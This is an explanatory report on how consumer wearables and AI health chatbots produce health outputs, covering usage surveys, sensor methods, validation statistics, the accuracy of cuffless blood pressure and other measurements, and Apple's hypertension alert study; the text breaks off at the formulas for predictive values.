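# Consumer AI health monitors and what happens when users act on unvalidated outputs

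## How consumer devices turn body signals into health feedback

A consumer health monitor is a wearable device or app, sold directly to the public, that gives users feedback about their health without a clinician's order or review. Smartwatches are the most common kind, and others include rings, wristbands and phone apps. Early models mostly counted steps. Current ones estimate pulse, blood oxygen and sleep stages, combine the estimates into daily scores, and send alerts about possible disease. Increasingly, they also come with a chatbot that explains the results and recommends what to do. In this report, an output is anything the product tells the user.

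Watch owners usually read their health data alone, whereas in a hospital a nurse or doctor usually reads many of the same numbers before anyone acts on them. Whether an output helps or harms the owner depends on how accurate it is and what the owner does next.

### How many people use them

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen per cent had used one to help decide whether to seek medical care, and 13% had uploaded personal medical information. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In a second KFF (2026) poll, of 2,480 US adults in May, 29% reported using a chatbot at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

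Other surveys found similar rates, though their questions differed. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% said they use them to work out what is causing symptoms. West Health (2026), working with Gallup, found a rate of one in four among more than 5,500 US adults surveyed between October and December 2025.

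Pew Research Center found that 37% of US adults had a smartwatch in 17–23 February 2026 (*About 4 in 10 U.S. adults have a smartwatch*). Ownership falls with age, from 44% of adults under 50 to 24% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch*). Rock Health, a venture fund that invests in digital health, found that 46% of 8,000 US adults owned a wearable of any kind in December 2025, up from 13% in 2015 (*What's your score?*). TechTarget reported that 83% of owners in that survey wore their device at least five days a week. Hajek and König (2026) found that 34.8% of 2,591 German adults aged 18 to 74 used a wearable in January 2026 (*Current use of specific wearables and factors that would motivate future use*). Tadeo, Seres and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that more than 600 million people worldwide own devices that track heart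 rate and steps (*Anticipating the Impact of AI on Diet and Exercise Apps*).

People who use wearables to track their health are healthier than average, so they have less illness for the devices to detect. *Wearable Health-Tracking Devices and Adherence to Physical Activity Guidelines Among US Adults* analyses a 2024 national survey of 6,686 people and reports that 40.9% used a wearable to track their health. Of those users, 12.6% rated their general health as fair or poor, compared with 20.4% of non-users.

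None of these figures measures how many people put watch data into a chatbot. KFF asked about uploading material such as test results and doctor's notes, and none of Pew's eight reasons mentioned wearables.

### One night of data

LEDs on the back of a smartwatch shine light into the skin, and a detector records how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels of the wrist, which absorbs more light, so less returns to the detector. This method, photoplethysmography (PPG), produces a signal with roughly one wave per heartbeat. A second sensor, the accelerometer, records movement.

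The light signal needs cleaning before it is useful. When the sleeper turns over, the watch shifts on the wrist, which can change the signal more than a heartbeat does. Software filters out changes too slow or too fast to be a pulse, and uses accelerometer data to find stretches that movement has probably spoiled. It can then discard those stretches or reconstruct them. Google's newest health features can reconstruct them. *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) describes a sensor model that can "fill in the blanks when your device misses a beat". The filled-in values are estimates of what the sensor would have recorded.

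The device calculates pulse mostly by counting waves in the cleaned signal. Waves one second apart mean 60 beats a minute. If successive gaps last 0.95 and then 1.05 seconds, the difference contributes to heart rate variability, which many products treat as a sign of recovery or strain.

Sleep stages require more inference. Sleep laboratories define them by brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, which an ordinary smartwatch doesn't record. Developers therefore train a machine-learning model to predict the laboratory's labels from pulse and movement alone, using data from nights when volunteers wore both the watch and the laboratory's electrodes. The sleep stages that users see at home are the model's predictions. Google's Blood Pressure Trends feature also relies on inference. As Thng explains, the watch gathers pulse and motion patterns throughout the month, and a foundation model (a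 large model that learns general patterns from a lot of data before engineers adapt it to one task) uses them to estimate a trend, without a cuff or calibration by the user.

By morning the software has a set of estimates. It can combine several into a score, often out of 100, using weights the company chooses. It can also send an alert when an estimate crosses a threshold.

In the last stage, software puts the result into words. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Google research prototype, which it distinguishes from any product on sale. A user asks what is wrong with their sleep and how to improve it. The chatbot replies that deep sleep makes up about 12.7% of the total, below a recommended 20–25%. At 12.7%, a seven-hour night would include about 53 minutes of deep sleep. The chatbot adds that the user's readiness score averages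 48.9, below an ideal range of 70–100. It says the two findings are probably related and asks about bedtime habits before offering recommendations.

### Four kinds of output

A measurement estimates a single bodily quantity, such as heart rate in beats per minute. When Apple launched its Watch Series 12 in September, it claimed that the watch has the most accurate heart-rate sensing in any wearable (Apple, 2026). This claim can be checked because other instruments can establish a person's true heart rate.

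Composite scores, by contrast, have no true value to be checked against. *Apple Watch adds an all-new Readiness app, here's how it works* (Hall, 2026) describes the app that arrived with the same watch as fitness-focused. Its readiness score has no unit, and no laboratory instrument measures readiness. A company can only test whether such a score predicts something else, such as next-day performance. Aliasgar Chittalia, an internist interviewed for the American Medical Association in *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables* (Berg), draws a similar line between heart rate, a more direct measure, and stress scores, calorie counts and sleep quality, which are algorithmic estimates.

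A condition alert links the user's data to a named disease. For example, Apple added hypertension notifications to its watch in 2025 (Christoffel, 2026, *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*). The fourth kind of feedback is written advice, which comes from products such as Google Health Coach, a paid chatbot built on Google's Gemini language models. Google began releasing it worldwide on 19 May 2026. The coach uses data on sleep, fitness, location and weather, and US users can also choose to connect their medical records.

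| Kind of output | Current example | Standing in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Heart rate on Apple Watch Series 12 | Heart rate for fitness use is ordinarily a wellness feature |
| Composite score | Apple's readiness score | Fitness scores are ordinarily wellness features |
| Condition alert | Apple's hypertension notifications | Cleared as a medical device in September 2025 |
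| Written advice | Google Health Coach | Sold for general wellness |

Clearance means that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed evidence and permitted the company to market the feature as a medical device. The agency does not enforce medical-device rules on general wellness products, which it regards as low-risk and meant only to support a healthy lifestyle. The status applies to each feature rather than to the whole watch. The $100 Fitbit Air band offers heart rate, alerts for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), blood oxygen, sleep stages and access to the coach, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A look at wearable adoption trends and who's using 'smart' devices*. Users cannot tell from wearing the band which of these outputs a regulator has reviewed.

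Google's Blood Pressure Trends shows how easily a wellness feature can be mistaken for a condition alert. It went live on 24 September 2026 with a companion feature for insulin resistance, a reduced response to insulin that often precedes type 2 diabetes. In the footnotes to Thng's announcement, Google describes both as general wellness features and states that they are "not a prescreener" for hypertension or diabetes. But the headline *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes* (Mehta, 2026) presents them as disease warnings, and *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Google says its tools can act as an early warning system for diabetes. A user who learns of the feature from the news has good reason to treat a rising trend as a screening result, even though Google disclaims that use.

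Regulatory status also varies by country. Google's Breathing Emergency Detection can call emergency services when the wearer's blood oxygen drops dangerously and the wearer does not respond. It carries the CE mark that European law requires and is available only in certain European countries. The FDA has neither cleared nor evaluated it.

### What "validated" means

To test an output, researchers compare it with a reference standard, the accepted measurement of the same thing. The standard is an arm cuff for blood pressure and an overnight laboratory recording for sleep stages. If the cuff shows a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg and a watch shows 132 mmHg, the watch reads 8 mmHg too low.

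A watch either sends a hypertension alert or doesn't, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. Suppose that in a trial of 100 people, repeated cuff readings show that 20 have hypertension and 80 do not. If the watch alerts 10 of the 20 and 4 of the 80, its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 95%. The company could lower the alert threshold to catch 15 of the 20, but the watch might then also alert 16 of the 80. Sensitivity would rise to 75% and specificity would fall to 80%. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

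An output is validated when testing has shown it to be accurate enough for a stated use in a stated population. Google reports that it checked its insulin-resistance feature against standard clinical blood tests, but it still warns users not to adjust medication based on the feature and excludes pregnant users. A trend can be good enough to prompt a conversation with a doctor but far too coarse to set a dose. In a footnote, Google's *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* bases a claim of improved sleep staging on tests against gold-standard measurements, but the improvement is over Google's own previous algorithm. This is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how close the new version comes to laboratory results or how accurate the underlying measurements are in general.

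Validating a device's sensor does not validate the advice based on its readings. In the prototype's example, even if the watch detected every heartbeat, the reply would still depend on the model's estimate of deep sleep, on 20–25% being the right target for this person, and on the assumptions that different bedtime habits would increase deep sleep and that more of it would help. The link between the two findings is also weaker than it sounds, because readiness scores commonly include sleep. A bad night can therefore lower the score without any independent sign of trouble. Heydari and colleagues evaluated their prototype with more than 7,000 ratings and other annotations across ten tasks. The tasks covered analysis plans, computer code, medical questions, diagnoses and the quality of conversations, but none measured whether people who followed the advice slept better.

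Correct information can also mislead users. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of HbA1c, a blood test of average blood sugar over recent months. A chatbot may explain the test accurately, but a patient may still misapply the explanation to their own result by leaving out other illnesses, treatment goals or the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often this happens.

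### Two errors and two responses

In the imaginary trial, four healthy people received an alert, and ten people with hypertension received none. Scores and written advice can produce the same two kinds of error. A low readiness score can worry someone who is well, and a chatbot can recommend rest to someone who needs an ambulance. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) documents chatbots advising both too little and too much urgency.

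The consequences of an output depend on whether the user acts on it or checks it first. A healthy person who acts on a false hypertension alert might take a relative's tablets or give up exercise. If the same person checks with a home cuff over several days, the false alarm leads to some lost time and worry, and perhaps a doctor's appointment. In Berg's interview, Chittalia recommends asking whether the alert has repeated and whether there are symptoms, and seeking care right away if it keeps recurring or comes with chest pain, shortness of breath, dizziness or fainting.

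Repeated readings are good at filtering out accidents such as a loose strap but poor at filtering out a fault that recurs every night, because the same sensor and model tend to produce the same mistake. Checking an alert requires a separate source of information, such as a blood pressure cuff or a clinician's examination. Google's coach is not a separate source for a Google alert, since it interprets data from the same watch.

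An ill person who gets a reassuring output is in a harder position. Acting on it means not seeking care, for example by skipping an appointment or leaving chest pain until Monday. A check would protect this person too, but there is no alert to prompt one. The user has to start from symptoms or a routine test that was already due, and has to know what the device can detect and when it was monitoring. Few users would guess these limits. According to a footnote in Thng's announcement, Breathing Emergency Detection does not operate after 30 minutes of sleep, so for most of the night the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the wearer is breathing normally.

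## How accurate the underlying measurements are

A watch measures some things much more accurately than others. Its resting heart rate reading is usually close to the true figure, while its calorie count can be far off. This section discusses blood pressure at the greatest length because a wrong reading can persuade someone to skip treatment, and because researchers have studied the technology closely enough to show where the errors come from.

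### How researchers report error

The error *e* is the device's reading minus the reference reading, so it is negative when the device reads too low. With *n* pairs of readings, the usual summaries are:

- Mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n. It shows whether the device reads too high or too low on average.
- Standard deviation of error = √[Σ(eᵢ − mean error)² / (n − 1)]. It shows how widely the errors scatter.
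- Limits of agreement = mean error ± 1.96 × standard deviation. About 95% of errors fall between them if the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
- Mean absolute error = Σ|eᵢ| / n. It gives the average size of an error, ignoring direction.
- Mean absolute percentage error = (100 / n) × Σ(|eᵢ| / reference valueᵢ). It expresses that size as a share of the true value.

Some accuracy statistics can make a useless device look accurate. Suppose a wristband displays 130 mmHg for everybody, and three people with true systolic pressures of 120, 130 and 140 try it. The errors are +10, 0 and −10, so the mean error is zero and the mean absolute percentage error only about 5%. The standard deviation of the errors, 10 mmHg, gives a better idea of the problem, with limits of agreement of roughly −20 to +20 mmHg.

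For an individual user, the standard deviation of the error usually matters most. US guidelines start to count hypertension at a systolic pressure of 130 mmHg. If a person's true pressure is 135 mmHg, a watch with no average error and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg will show a reading below 130 about 27% of the time. With a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, it will do so about 34% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next. If they are, averaging four readings reduces the standard deviation from 8 to 4 and the chance of a falsely normal result to about 11%. Averaging does not remove an error that all four readings share, such as one from a bad calibration.

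### What a pulse wave reveals about blood pressure

A cuff presses on an artery until the blood flow changes, so its reading depends directly on pressure. An optical sensor detects blood volume. *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* (Cisnal, Podder and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between blood volume and pressure as "indirect and non-unique", meaning that similar optical signals can come from different pressures.

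The wave does contain some relevant information. Its shape, including how steeply it rises and how wide it is, depends partly on how stiff the arteries are and how tightly the small vessels have constricted. Timing is a second clue, because a pulse travels faster through a stiffer artery, and higher pressure stiffens the artery wall. The Moens–Korteweg equation gives the speed as

v = √(Eh / 2ρr)

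where E is the stiffness of the wall, h its thickness, ρ the density of blood and r the radius of the artery. A device that also records the heart's electrical signal can time the pulse from the heartbeat to the wrist. That interval includes the short delay before the heart ejects any blood, however, and the delay itself changes with exertion and stress. A watch with one optical sensor and no electrical recording has to work mainly from shape.

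Age also stiffens arteries, so the same fast pulse speed may accompany different blood pressures in a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old. *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram* expresses blood pressure as a function, bp = f(hr, visc, stif, …), where the sensor captures heart rate well but may miss blood viscosity and vessel stiffness. The usual remedy is calibration, in which the user takes one or more cuff readings while wearing the device and the software adjusts the function to fit that person.

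After a user calibrates a cuffless blood pressure monitor with a cuff, the number it displays is often the cuff reading plus an estimated change. The number's accuracy depends on the quality of the cuff, the user's skill with it and how often the user recalibrates, according to Cohen and Brady (2025) in *Top Things to Know*, their summary of an American Heart Association statement. Some products skip the cuff and use details such as age, sex and weight, which makes blood pressure harder to estimate.

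Everyday conditions add more error. Lowering the wrist by 10 centimetres raises the pressure in its arteries by nearly 8 mmHg because of the weight of the blood above, even though pressure at the heart has not changed. Movement, a loose strap and ambient light also alter the signal.

### Scoring well by repeating the cuff

Suppose a user calibrates a watch at 128 mmHg, and over the next few hours at a desk their true pressure is 126, 131, 129 and 124. Software that displayed 128 regardless of the sensor's readings would look very accurate, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 mmHg. But if the user's pressure later rose to 155, the display would be 27 mmHg too low.

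Researchers can check whether a device's pulse-wave data improves its blood pressure estimates by comparing the device with a simple baseline prediction that uses no pulse wave. The baseline is the last cuff value for a calibrated device, and can be the average pressure of people of the same age and sex for an uncalibrated one. *Photoplethysmography-Based Blood Pressure Monitoring Could Improve Patient Outcome during Anesthesia Induction* warns that correlation coefficients across a whole group can be high merely because some people have much higher pressure than others, even if the device misses every change within each person.

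Microsoft Research's Aurora project compared cuffless methods of measuring blood pressure in 1,125 people aged 21 to 85 with a wide range of blood pressures. In *A Comparison of Wearable Tonometry, Photoplethysmography, and Electrocardiography for Cuffless Measurement*, Mieloszyk, Twede and colleagues report that tonometry, which uses a sensor pressed against the artery at the wrist, gave the best results. It beat their baselines, with a mean systolic error of 0.32 mmHg and a standard deviation of 9.8 mmHg in the laboratory. Optical sensors, the kind in most watches, did less well. *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* describes another comparison from the project, in which models using pulse waves, including those from tonometry, were not significantly better than models using only demographic data. The two papers disagree about tonometry, but neither offers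 much evidence that optical watches can measure blood pressure accurately.

The results also depended on who was tested. The standard deviation with tonometry fell from 9.8 to 7.8 mmHg among younger participants and to 8.1 among those with normal blood pressure. Developers had mostly tested earlier devices on small groups of young, healthy people, according to Microsoft, so the published errors for those devices probably understate the errors for older people with hypertension.

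### Results from 86 methods and two products

Cisnal and colleagues reviewed 86 published methods for estimating blood pressure without a cuff. None of the studies reported a baseline. The reviewers found one other study that did, in which several models based on pulse timing were not significantly better than repeating the calibration value.

Across the 46 studies that the reviewers could pool, the mean systolic error was 1.12 mmHg (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.47). A mean error near zero can hide large errors in both directions, as with the wristband that always displays 130. The studies also differed so much that Cisnal and colleagues warn against treating the pooled figure as a benchmark. Only 19 of the 86 studies reported errors within the limits of at least one recognised standard, and 12 of those had at least 85 participants.

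No study was rated at low risk of bias. A common fault was using data from the same people for both training and testing. A model trained on someone's pulse waves and cuff readings can match that person's test data to their training data and output roughly the right blood pressure, but this would not work for a new customer. Of 73 studies that split their data or used cross-validation, 48 did not separate the data by person. Another weakness was that 31 studies used recordings from the MIMIC databases of intensive-care patients, who lie in bed and whose pulse waves differ from those of people walking about.

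*Non-invasive blood pressure monitoring using wearables for cardiovascular risk assessment* (Zwahlen, Pavicic and colleagues, 2026) covers 245 publications. The mean absolute systolic error of the optical methods ranged from 0.2 to 23 mmHg, and none of the publications gave separate accuracy figures for women and men. The review describes a study that had to discard 60% of its data from outside hospital and was still much less accurate there than in hospital. Discarding poor recordings can also change the population. In a worked example from the review, quality checks removed 20 participants, which lowered the share with stage 2 hypertension (the more severe category) from 18.4% to 10.0% and left a group that was easier to predict.

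These reviews mostly concern research methods, and companies generally keep their algorithms private, so independent tests of finished products are valuable, although they tend to be small. *Validation of a popular consumer-grade cuffless blood pressure device* (Orini, 2025) compared an Aktiia wristband with a medical 24-hour cuff monitor in 31 people who wore both at the same time. The limits of agreement were about −30 to +30 mmHg for systolic pressure. The wristband identified about half of the people whose 24-hour average was high and correctly gave a normal result to about 80% of the others.

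The comparison was somewhat unfair to the band, which takes readings only at rest, while the cuff inflated on a schedule whatever the wearer was doing. Orini therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of readings taken within ten minutes of each other and at similar heart rates, but agreement did not improve.

*Smartwatch-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Demonstrates Insufficient Accuracy*, an earlier test of a Samsung watch in 40 patients, found that the watch overestimated low systolic pressures and underestimated high ones. This pattern is more worrying because a person with dangerously high pressure could see a lower reading, and the error would be largest for those who most needed an accurate one. The watch was a 2019 model, so the result may not apply to current ones.

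### Which standards test for this

The best-known standard for blood pressure monitors dates from 2018 and assumes the device has a cuff. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* explains that the standard requires a test on at least 85 people and, as its first criterion, a mean error within 5 mmHg with a standard deviation within 8 mmHg. A second criterion limits the errors in each person's average. A device that read 5 mmHg too low on average, with a standard deviation of 8, would meet the first criterion, but half its readings for a user with a true pressure of 135 would be below 130.

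The larger problem is that volunteers sit still throughout the test. Nothing changes, so a device that only repeats its calibration value does well. Later protocols are designed to address this.

| Standard or protocol | Intended for | How it deals with change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 81060-2 (2018) | Automatic cuffs | Tests people at rest |
| IEEE 1708a (2019) | Cuffless wearables | Requires shifts from the calibration value, up to 30 mmHg systolic |
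| ISO 81060-3 (2022) | Continuous monitors | Tests accuracy, stability and response to change |
| European Society of Hypertension (2023) | Cuffless devices | Includes tests of arm position, sleep and recalibration |
| ISO 81060-7 (draft) | Cuffless devices that take intermittent readings | Not yet published |

The last row applies to most consumer products, because they take intermittent readings. ISO (2026) opened a ballot on a second committee draft on 19 August. An FDA press officer told MDedge that the maker of a calibrated device must specify how long its readings remain accurate and test the device over that whole period.

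The American Heart Association's experts predicted that testing under the draft would involve awake people in a laboratory, and would therefore reveal little about sleep or the response to drugs. Alpert, Sola and Friedman defended laboratory protocols in *Letter to the Editor*, a reply posted in February 2026, arguing that they have supported tens of millions of useful monitors over four decades. Sola works for Aktiia, and Friedman discloses ties to it. Those monitors were overwhelmingly cuffs, which weakens the precedent. A cuff makes a fresh physical measurement every time, so a good result in the laboratory is decent evidence of a good result at home. A calibrated optical device, however, can be accurate at rest and become inaccurate as soon as blood pressure changes.

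The 2025 US hypertension guideline advises against using cuffless devices for clinical decisions until they become more precise, according to the American Heart Association's *CHTI Newsletter 1225* (2026). The scientific statement summarised in Caiani's *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (2026) takes the same position. Apple's hypertension notification avoids some of these problems because it never displays a blood pressure reading, so its accuracy has to be judged as that of an alert.

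### Heart rate, oxygen, sleep, fitness and glucose

For most other measurements, the evidence is broader but older. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 earlier reviews covering more than 150 series of devices. The literature search was done in February 2023, so many of the products are no longer sold. Heart rate and the detection of atrial fibrillation had the strongest support among 17 measurements.

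Heart rate is easier to measure than blood pressure because the software mostly has to count pulse waves. Errors occur mainly when movement hides those waves. The reviews found lower accuracy during cycling and, for Fitbits, during hard exercise. Two of them also reported lower accuracy in people with darker skin. Melanin absorbs some of the sensor's light before it reaches the blood, which weakens the signal. It absorbs less red light than green, so red sensors may reduce the problem.

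Skin tone matters more for blood oxygen than for heart rate, because the device needs the exact amount of light as well as its rhythm. It shines red and infrared light into the skin and compares how much of each returns, since blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red and more infrared. Software converts the ratio into a percentage using results from volunteers whose blood a laboratory has analysed. If few of those volunteers had dark skin, the conversion may be less accurate for people who do. Hospital fingertip oximeters, which use the same principle, overestimate oxygen more often in patients with darker skin, so a normal reading can hide a dangerous fall. Movement also disturbs a wrist sensor more easily than a fingertip clip, because the watch measures reflected light, while the clip measures light that has passed through the finger.

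Few developers of cuffless blood pressure methods have collected the data needed to check whether skin tone affects accuracy. Only one of the 86 studies that Cisnal and colleagues reviewed recorded skin tone, and it did not use the standard Fitzpatrick scale.

The basic weakness of sleep tracking is that a person lying awake and still resembles a sleeper. In the reviews that Kaplan and colleagues collected, Fitbits consistently overestimated total sleep time compared with laboratory recordings. Some older models underestimated time awake during the night in "normal" mode and overestimated it in "sensitive" mode, so a user who changed the setting could appear to go from sleeping well to sleeping badly.

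Separating sleep into stages is harder than separating sleep from waking, and percentage agreement with laboratory results can make it look easier than it is. Light sleep takes up about half of a typical adult's night, so a program that labelled every minute "light sleep" would agree with the laboratory about half the time. Small errors can also lead to unnecessary advice. The user in the Google prototype's example had 12.7% deep sleep. If the device had mislabelled 31 minutes of deep sleep as light in a seven-hour night, the true share would have been 20%, which is within the recommended range.

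The reference standard for VO₂ max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exertion, is a test in which the person runs or cycles to exhaustion while wearing a mask that measures the air they breathe. A watch instead compares heart rate with pace during ordinary exercise and extrapolates to the maximum heart rate, which it often has to estimate from age. Suppose a runner uses 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute at rest, with a pulse of 60, and 30 at a pulse of 140. Extending that line to a maximum of 180 beats per minute gives a VO₂ max of about 43. If the runner's true maximum is 190, the answer should be nearly 47, so the estimate is 7% too low even if the sensor counts every beat correctly. Heart drugs that slow the pulse, such as beta blockers, can distort the estimate further. If a chatbot treats the estimate as a laboratory result, its advice will be based on the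 same errors.

Calorie counts involve similar guesswork and are inaccurate. In one review that Kaplan and colleagues included, the mean absolute percentage error of Apple Watch energy estimates ranged from 14% to 211% across studies. Even with a 14% error, a watch could record a 300-calorie walk as 342 calories.

Of all the measurements, a wrong glucose reading could do harm fastest, because people with diabetes may use it to decide how much insulin to inject. Too much insulin can cause confusion, coma or death within hours. In February 2024 the FDA warned the public not to use smartwatches or rings that claim to measure blood glucose without piercing the skin, and said it had not authorised any such device. The warning did not cover watches that display readings from a separate glucose monitor with a thin filament under the skin. Measuring glucose with light is difficult because glucose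 makes up only about a thousandth of the blood by weight and absorbs light weakly, while water and other substances absorb far more.

### Scores with nothing to check them against

A stress score usually starts from heart rate variability, which is harder to measure than the pulse. In one evaluation that Kaplan and colleagues describe, an Apple Watch missed about 10% of beats. If beats come one second apart and the watch misses one, it records a two-second gap. Unless the software catches the mistake, the wearer's heart rate appears far more variable than it is.

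Even perfectly measured heart rate variability would not show whether a person is stressed, because alcohol, a fever, a hard workout and an exciting football match can all change it. Researchers could compare a device's stress score with a questionnaire or with levels of the hormone cortisol, but the questionnaire measures how people feel, while cortisol reflects a bodily response that also varies with the time of day. The two can disagree without either being wrong, since someone can feel calm while their body is working hard.

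Composite scores are also hard to verify, because each company sets its own weights and no instrument can show whose score is right. Suppose a user gets 80 for sleep and 50 for heart rate variability on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. A company that gives sleep 70% of the weight will report readiness of 71 on Monday and 59 on Tuesday. A competitor that gives it 30% will report 59 on Monday and 71 on Tuesday. The first company's app will recommend a hard run on Monday, and the competitor's will recommend it on Tuesday.

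Researchers can at least test a "heart health" score by following users for years and recording who has a heart attack. They should also check whether the score predicts heart attacks better than age, smoking and cholesterol do. Zwahlen and colleagues found promising results for predicting cardiovascular risk from wearables, but researchers had rarely confirmed them in a new group of people. Apps often have less evidence behind them. Chauhan, Vavken and Jacob (2025), in *Mobile Apps and Wearable Devices for Cardiovascular Health*, examined 20 heart-health apps available in Switzerland and found that eight cited research to support their claims and four had medical certification.

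### Trends within one person, and Google's Health Guardian

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that a trend may be useful even when no single reading is, because a watch that always reads 8 mmHg too low will still show a 10 mmHg rise correctly. Google's monthly Blood Pressure Trends report, part of the Health Guardian features, depends on this argument.

When errors are random, averaging many readings makes a change easier to detect. Thirty nightly blood pressure readings, each with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, produce a monthly average with a standard deviation of about 1.5 mmHg. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 2.1 mmHg, so a true rise of 5 mmHg would probably be visible.

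But real errors don't cancel out so completely. In the Aurora project, the standard deviation of the systolic error was 9.8 mmHg for laboratory readings and 8.7 mmHg for 24-hour averages. If the errors had been independent, averaging four readings would have halved it. Readings are harder to get right during daily life, which may explain some of the shortfall, but much of the error evidently persisted in each person all day. A constant error wouldn't distort a trend, but one that drifted over several months would look just like a change in blood pressure. Such drift could happen because the wearer gained weight or tightened the strap, or because the company updated its software.

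A model can also understate a trend. If it relies heavily on the user's calibration value or age and picks up only 30% of any true change, a rise of 15 mmHg will appear as 4.5 mmHg. Orini found signs of this in the Aktiia band, which significantly underestimated both the normal fall in pressure at night and its variability. *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results* found that a sensor on the upper arm did follow large changes that researchers induced in healthy adults. But those changes took place within an experiment, and a monthly report has to detect small changes over a much longer period.

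Google has published few of the figures that would answer these doubts about its feature. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) notes that the company describes Blood Pressure Trends as backed by clinical research, but that description doesn't include the size of the errors. Google's check of its insulin-resistance feature doesn't provide it either, because that feature estimates something else. To judge the blood pressure reports, an outsider would need the standard deviation of the error in people whose data was not used to develop the model, and a comparison with a baseline that used only age, sex and weight. Blood pressure tends to rise with age and weight, so a report could be right about many users even if the watch contributed very little.

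The most convincing test would be to compare the watch's monthly trend with regular cuff readings in people whose blood pressure really changes, for instance after they start medication. Cisnal and colleagues write that nobody has investigated how blood pressure drugs affect the validity of cuffless measurements. Until someone does, patients have no good reason to rely on the watch to judge whether a new tablet is working.

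## What an alert, or the lack of one, says about illness

Users of Apple's hypertension notification either get an alert or don't. How much either result should change a user's mind about whether they have hypertension depends on how accurate the feature is and how common undiagnosed hypertension is among people like them.

### How the watch decides

About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of the optical pulse signal if its accelerometer shows that the wearer is sitting still. According to Apple's validation paper (2025), a deep-learning model then reduces each recording to a set of features, such as aspects of the wave's shape. Apple trained this model on recordings from more than 86,000 people, without any blood pressure data. A simpler model, trained on data from more than 9,800 people who had also used a cuff at home, turns the features into a risk score. The software discards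 scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and sends an alert if the average is above a threshold. It then starts a new 30-day period.

The FDA's clearance covers people aged 22 and over who have never been diagnosed with hypertension. The feature is not for use in pregnancy or for checking whether treatment is working. The clearance document, FDA (2025), warns that "the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension".

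Hypertension notifications work on the Series 9, the Ultra 2 and later models, but not on the cheaper SE. MacRumors' *Upgrading to Apple Watch Series 12 Could Cost You Hypertension Notifications* (2026) reported in September that the Series 12 and Ultra 4 might lack the feature at launch in some regions because Apple was still waiting for clearances. A month earlier, Christoffel had reported that the FDA was reviewing an upgraded version. Apple's published accuracy figures are for the 2025 version.

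### Apple's validation study

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension and chose some of them because they had risk factors for it. For 30 days, they wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and took their blood pressure every morning and evening with an Omron upper-arm cuff. Apple counted people as having hypertension if their average was at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 mmHg diastolic (the lower number in a reading, the pressure between heartbeats). A month of home readings is a good reference standard, and a better one than a single clinic visit. Of those enrolled, 1,863 provided enough data.

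| Average home blood pressure (mmHg) | People | Received an alert | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated: 120–129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130–134 or 80–84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension: 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2% (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 45.3%). It gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3% (90.6% to 93.7%).

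More than half of the 99 false alerts went to people with elevated blood pressure. Apple argues that these people may benefit from talking to a doctor and changing their habits. That is reasonable, since someone whose systolic pressure averages 128 is not much healthier than someone whose average is 131. The missed cases are more worrying, because 130 of the 344 people with hypertension who got no alert had stage 2. Apple's paper describes the feature as notifying "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which overstates the actual figure of 41%.

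The Japanese regulator's *Review Summary* (PMDA, 2026) gives the study's targets as 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The feature could have missed seven in ten people with hypertension and still met the sensitivity target.

A user can also get no alert because the watch collected too little data to produce a result. In the Japanese analysis, whose counts differ slightly from the American ones, this happened to 83 of 1,942 people. At home, people who often leave the watch on its charger may also have too little data, and the feature sends them no alert.

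### From accuracy to probability

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the watch performs in people whose condition researchers already know. A user who has just received an alert needs to know something different, which is the chance that it is right. This is the alert's positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the chance that a user who gets no alert really is free of hypertension. Both depend on the prevalence *p*, the share of similar people who have the condition:

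- Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]
- Negative predictive value = [specificity × (1 − p)] / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

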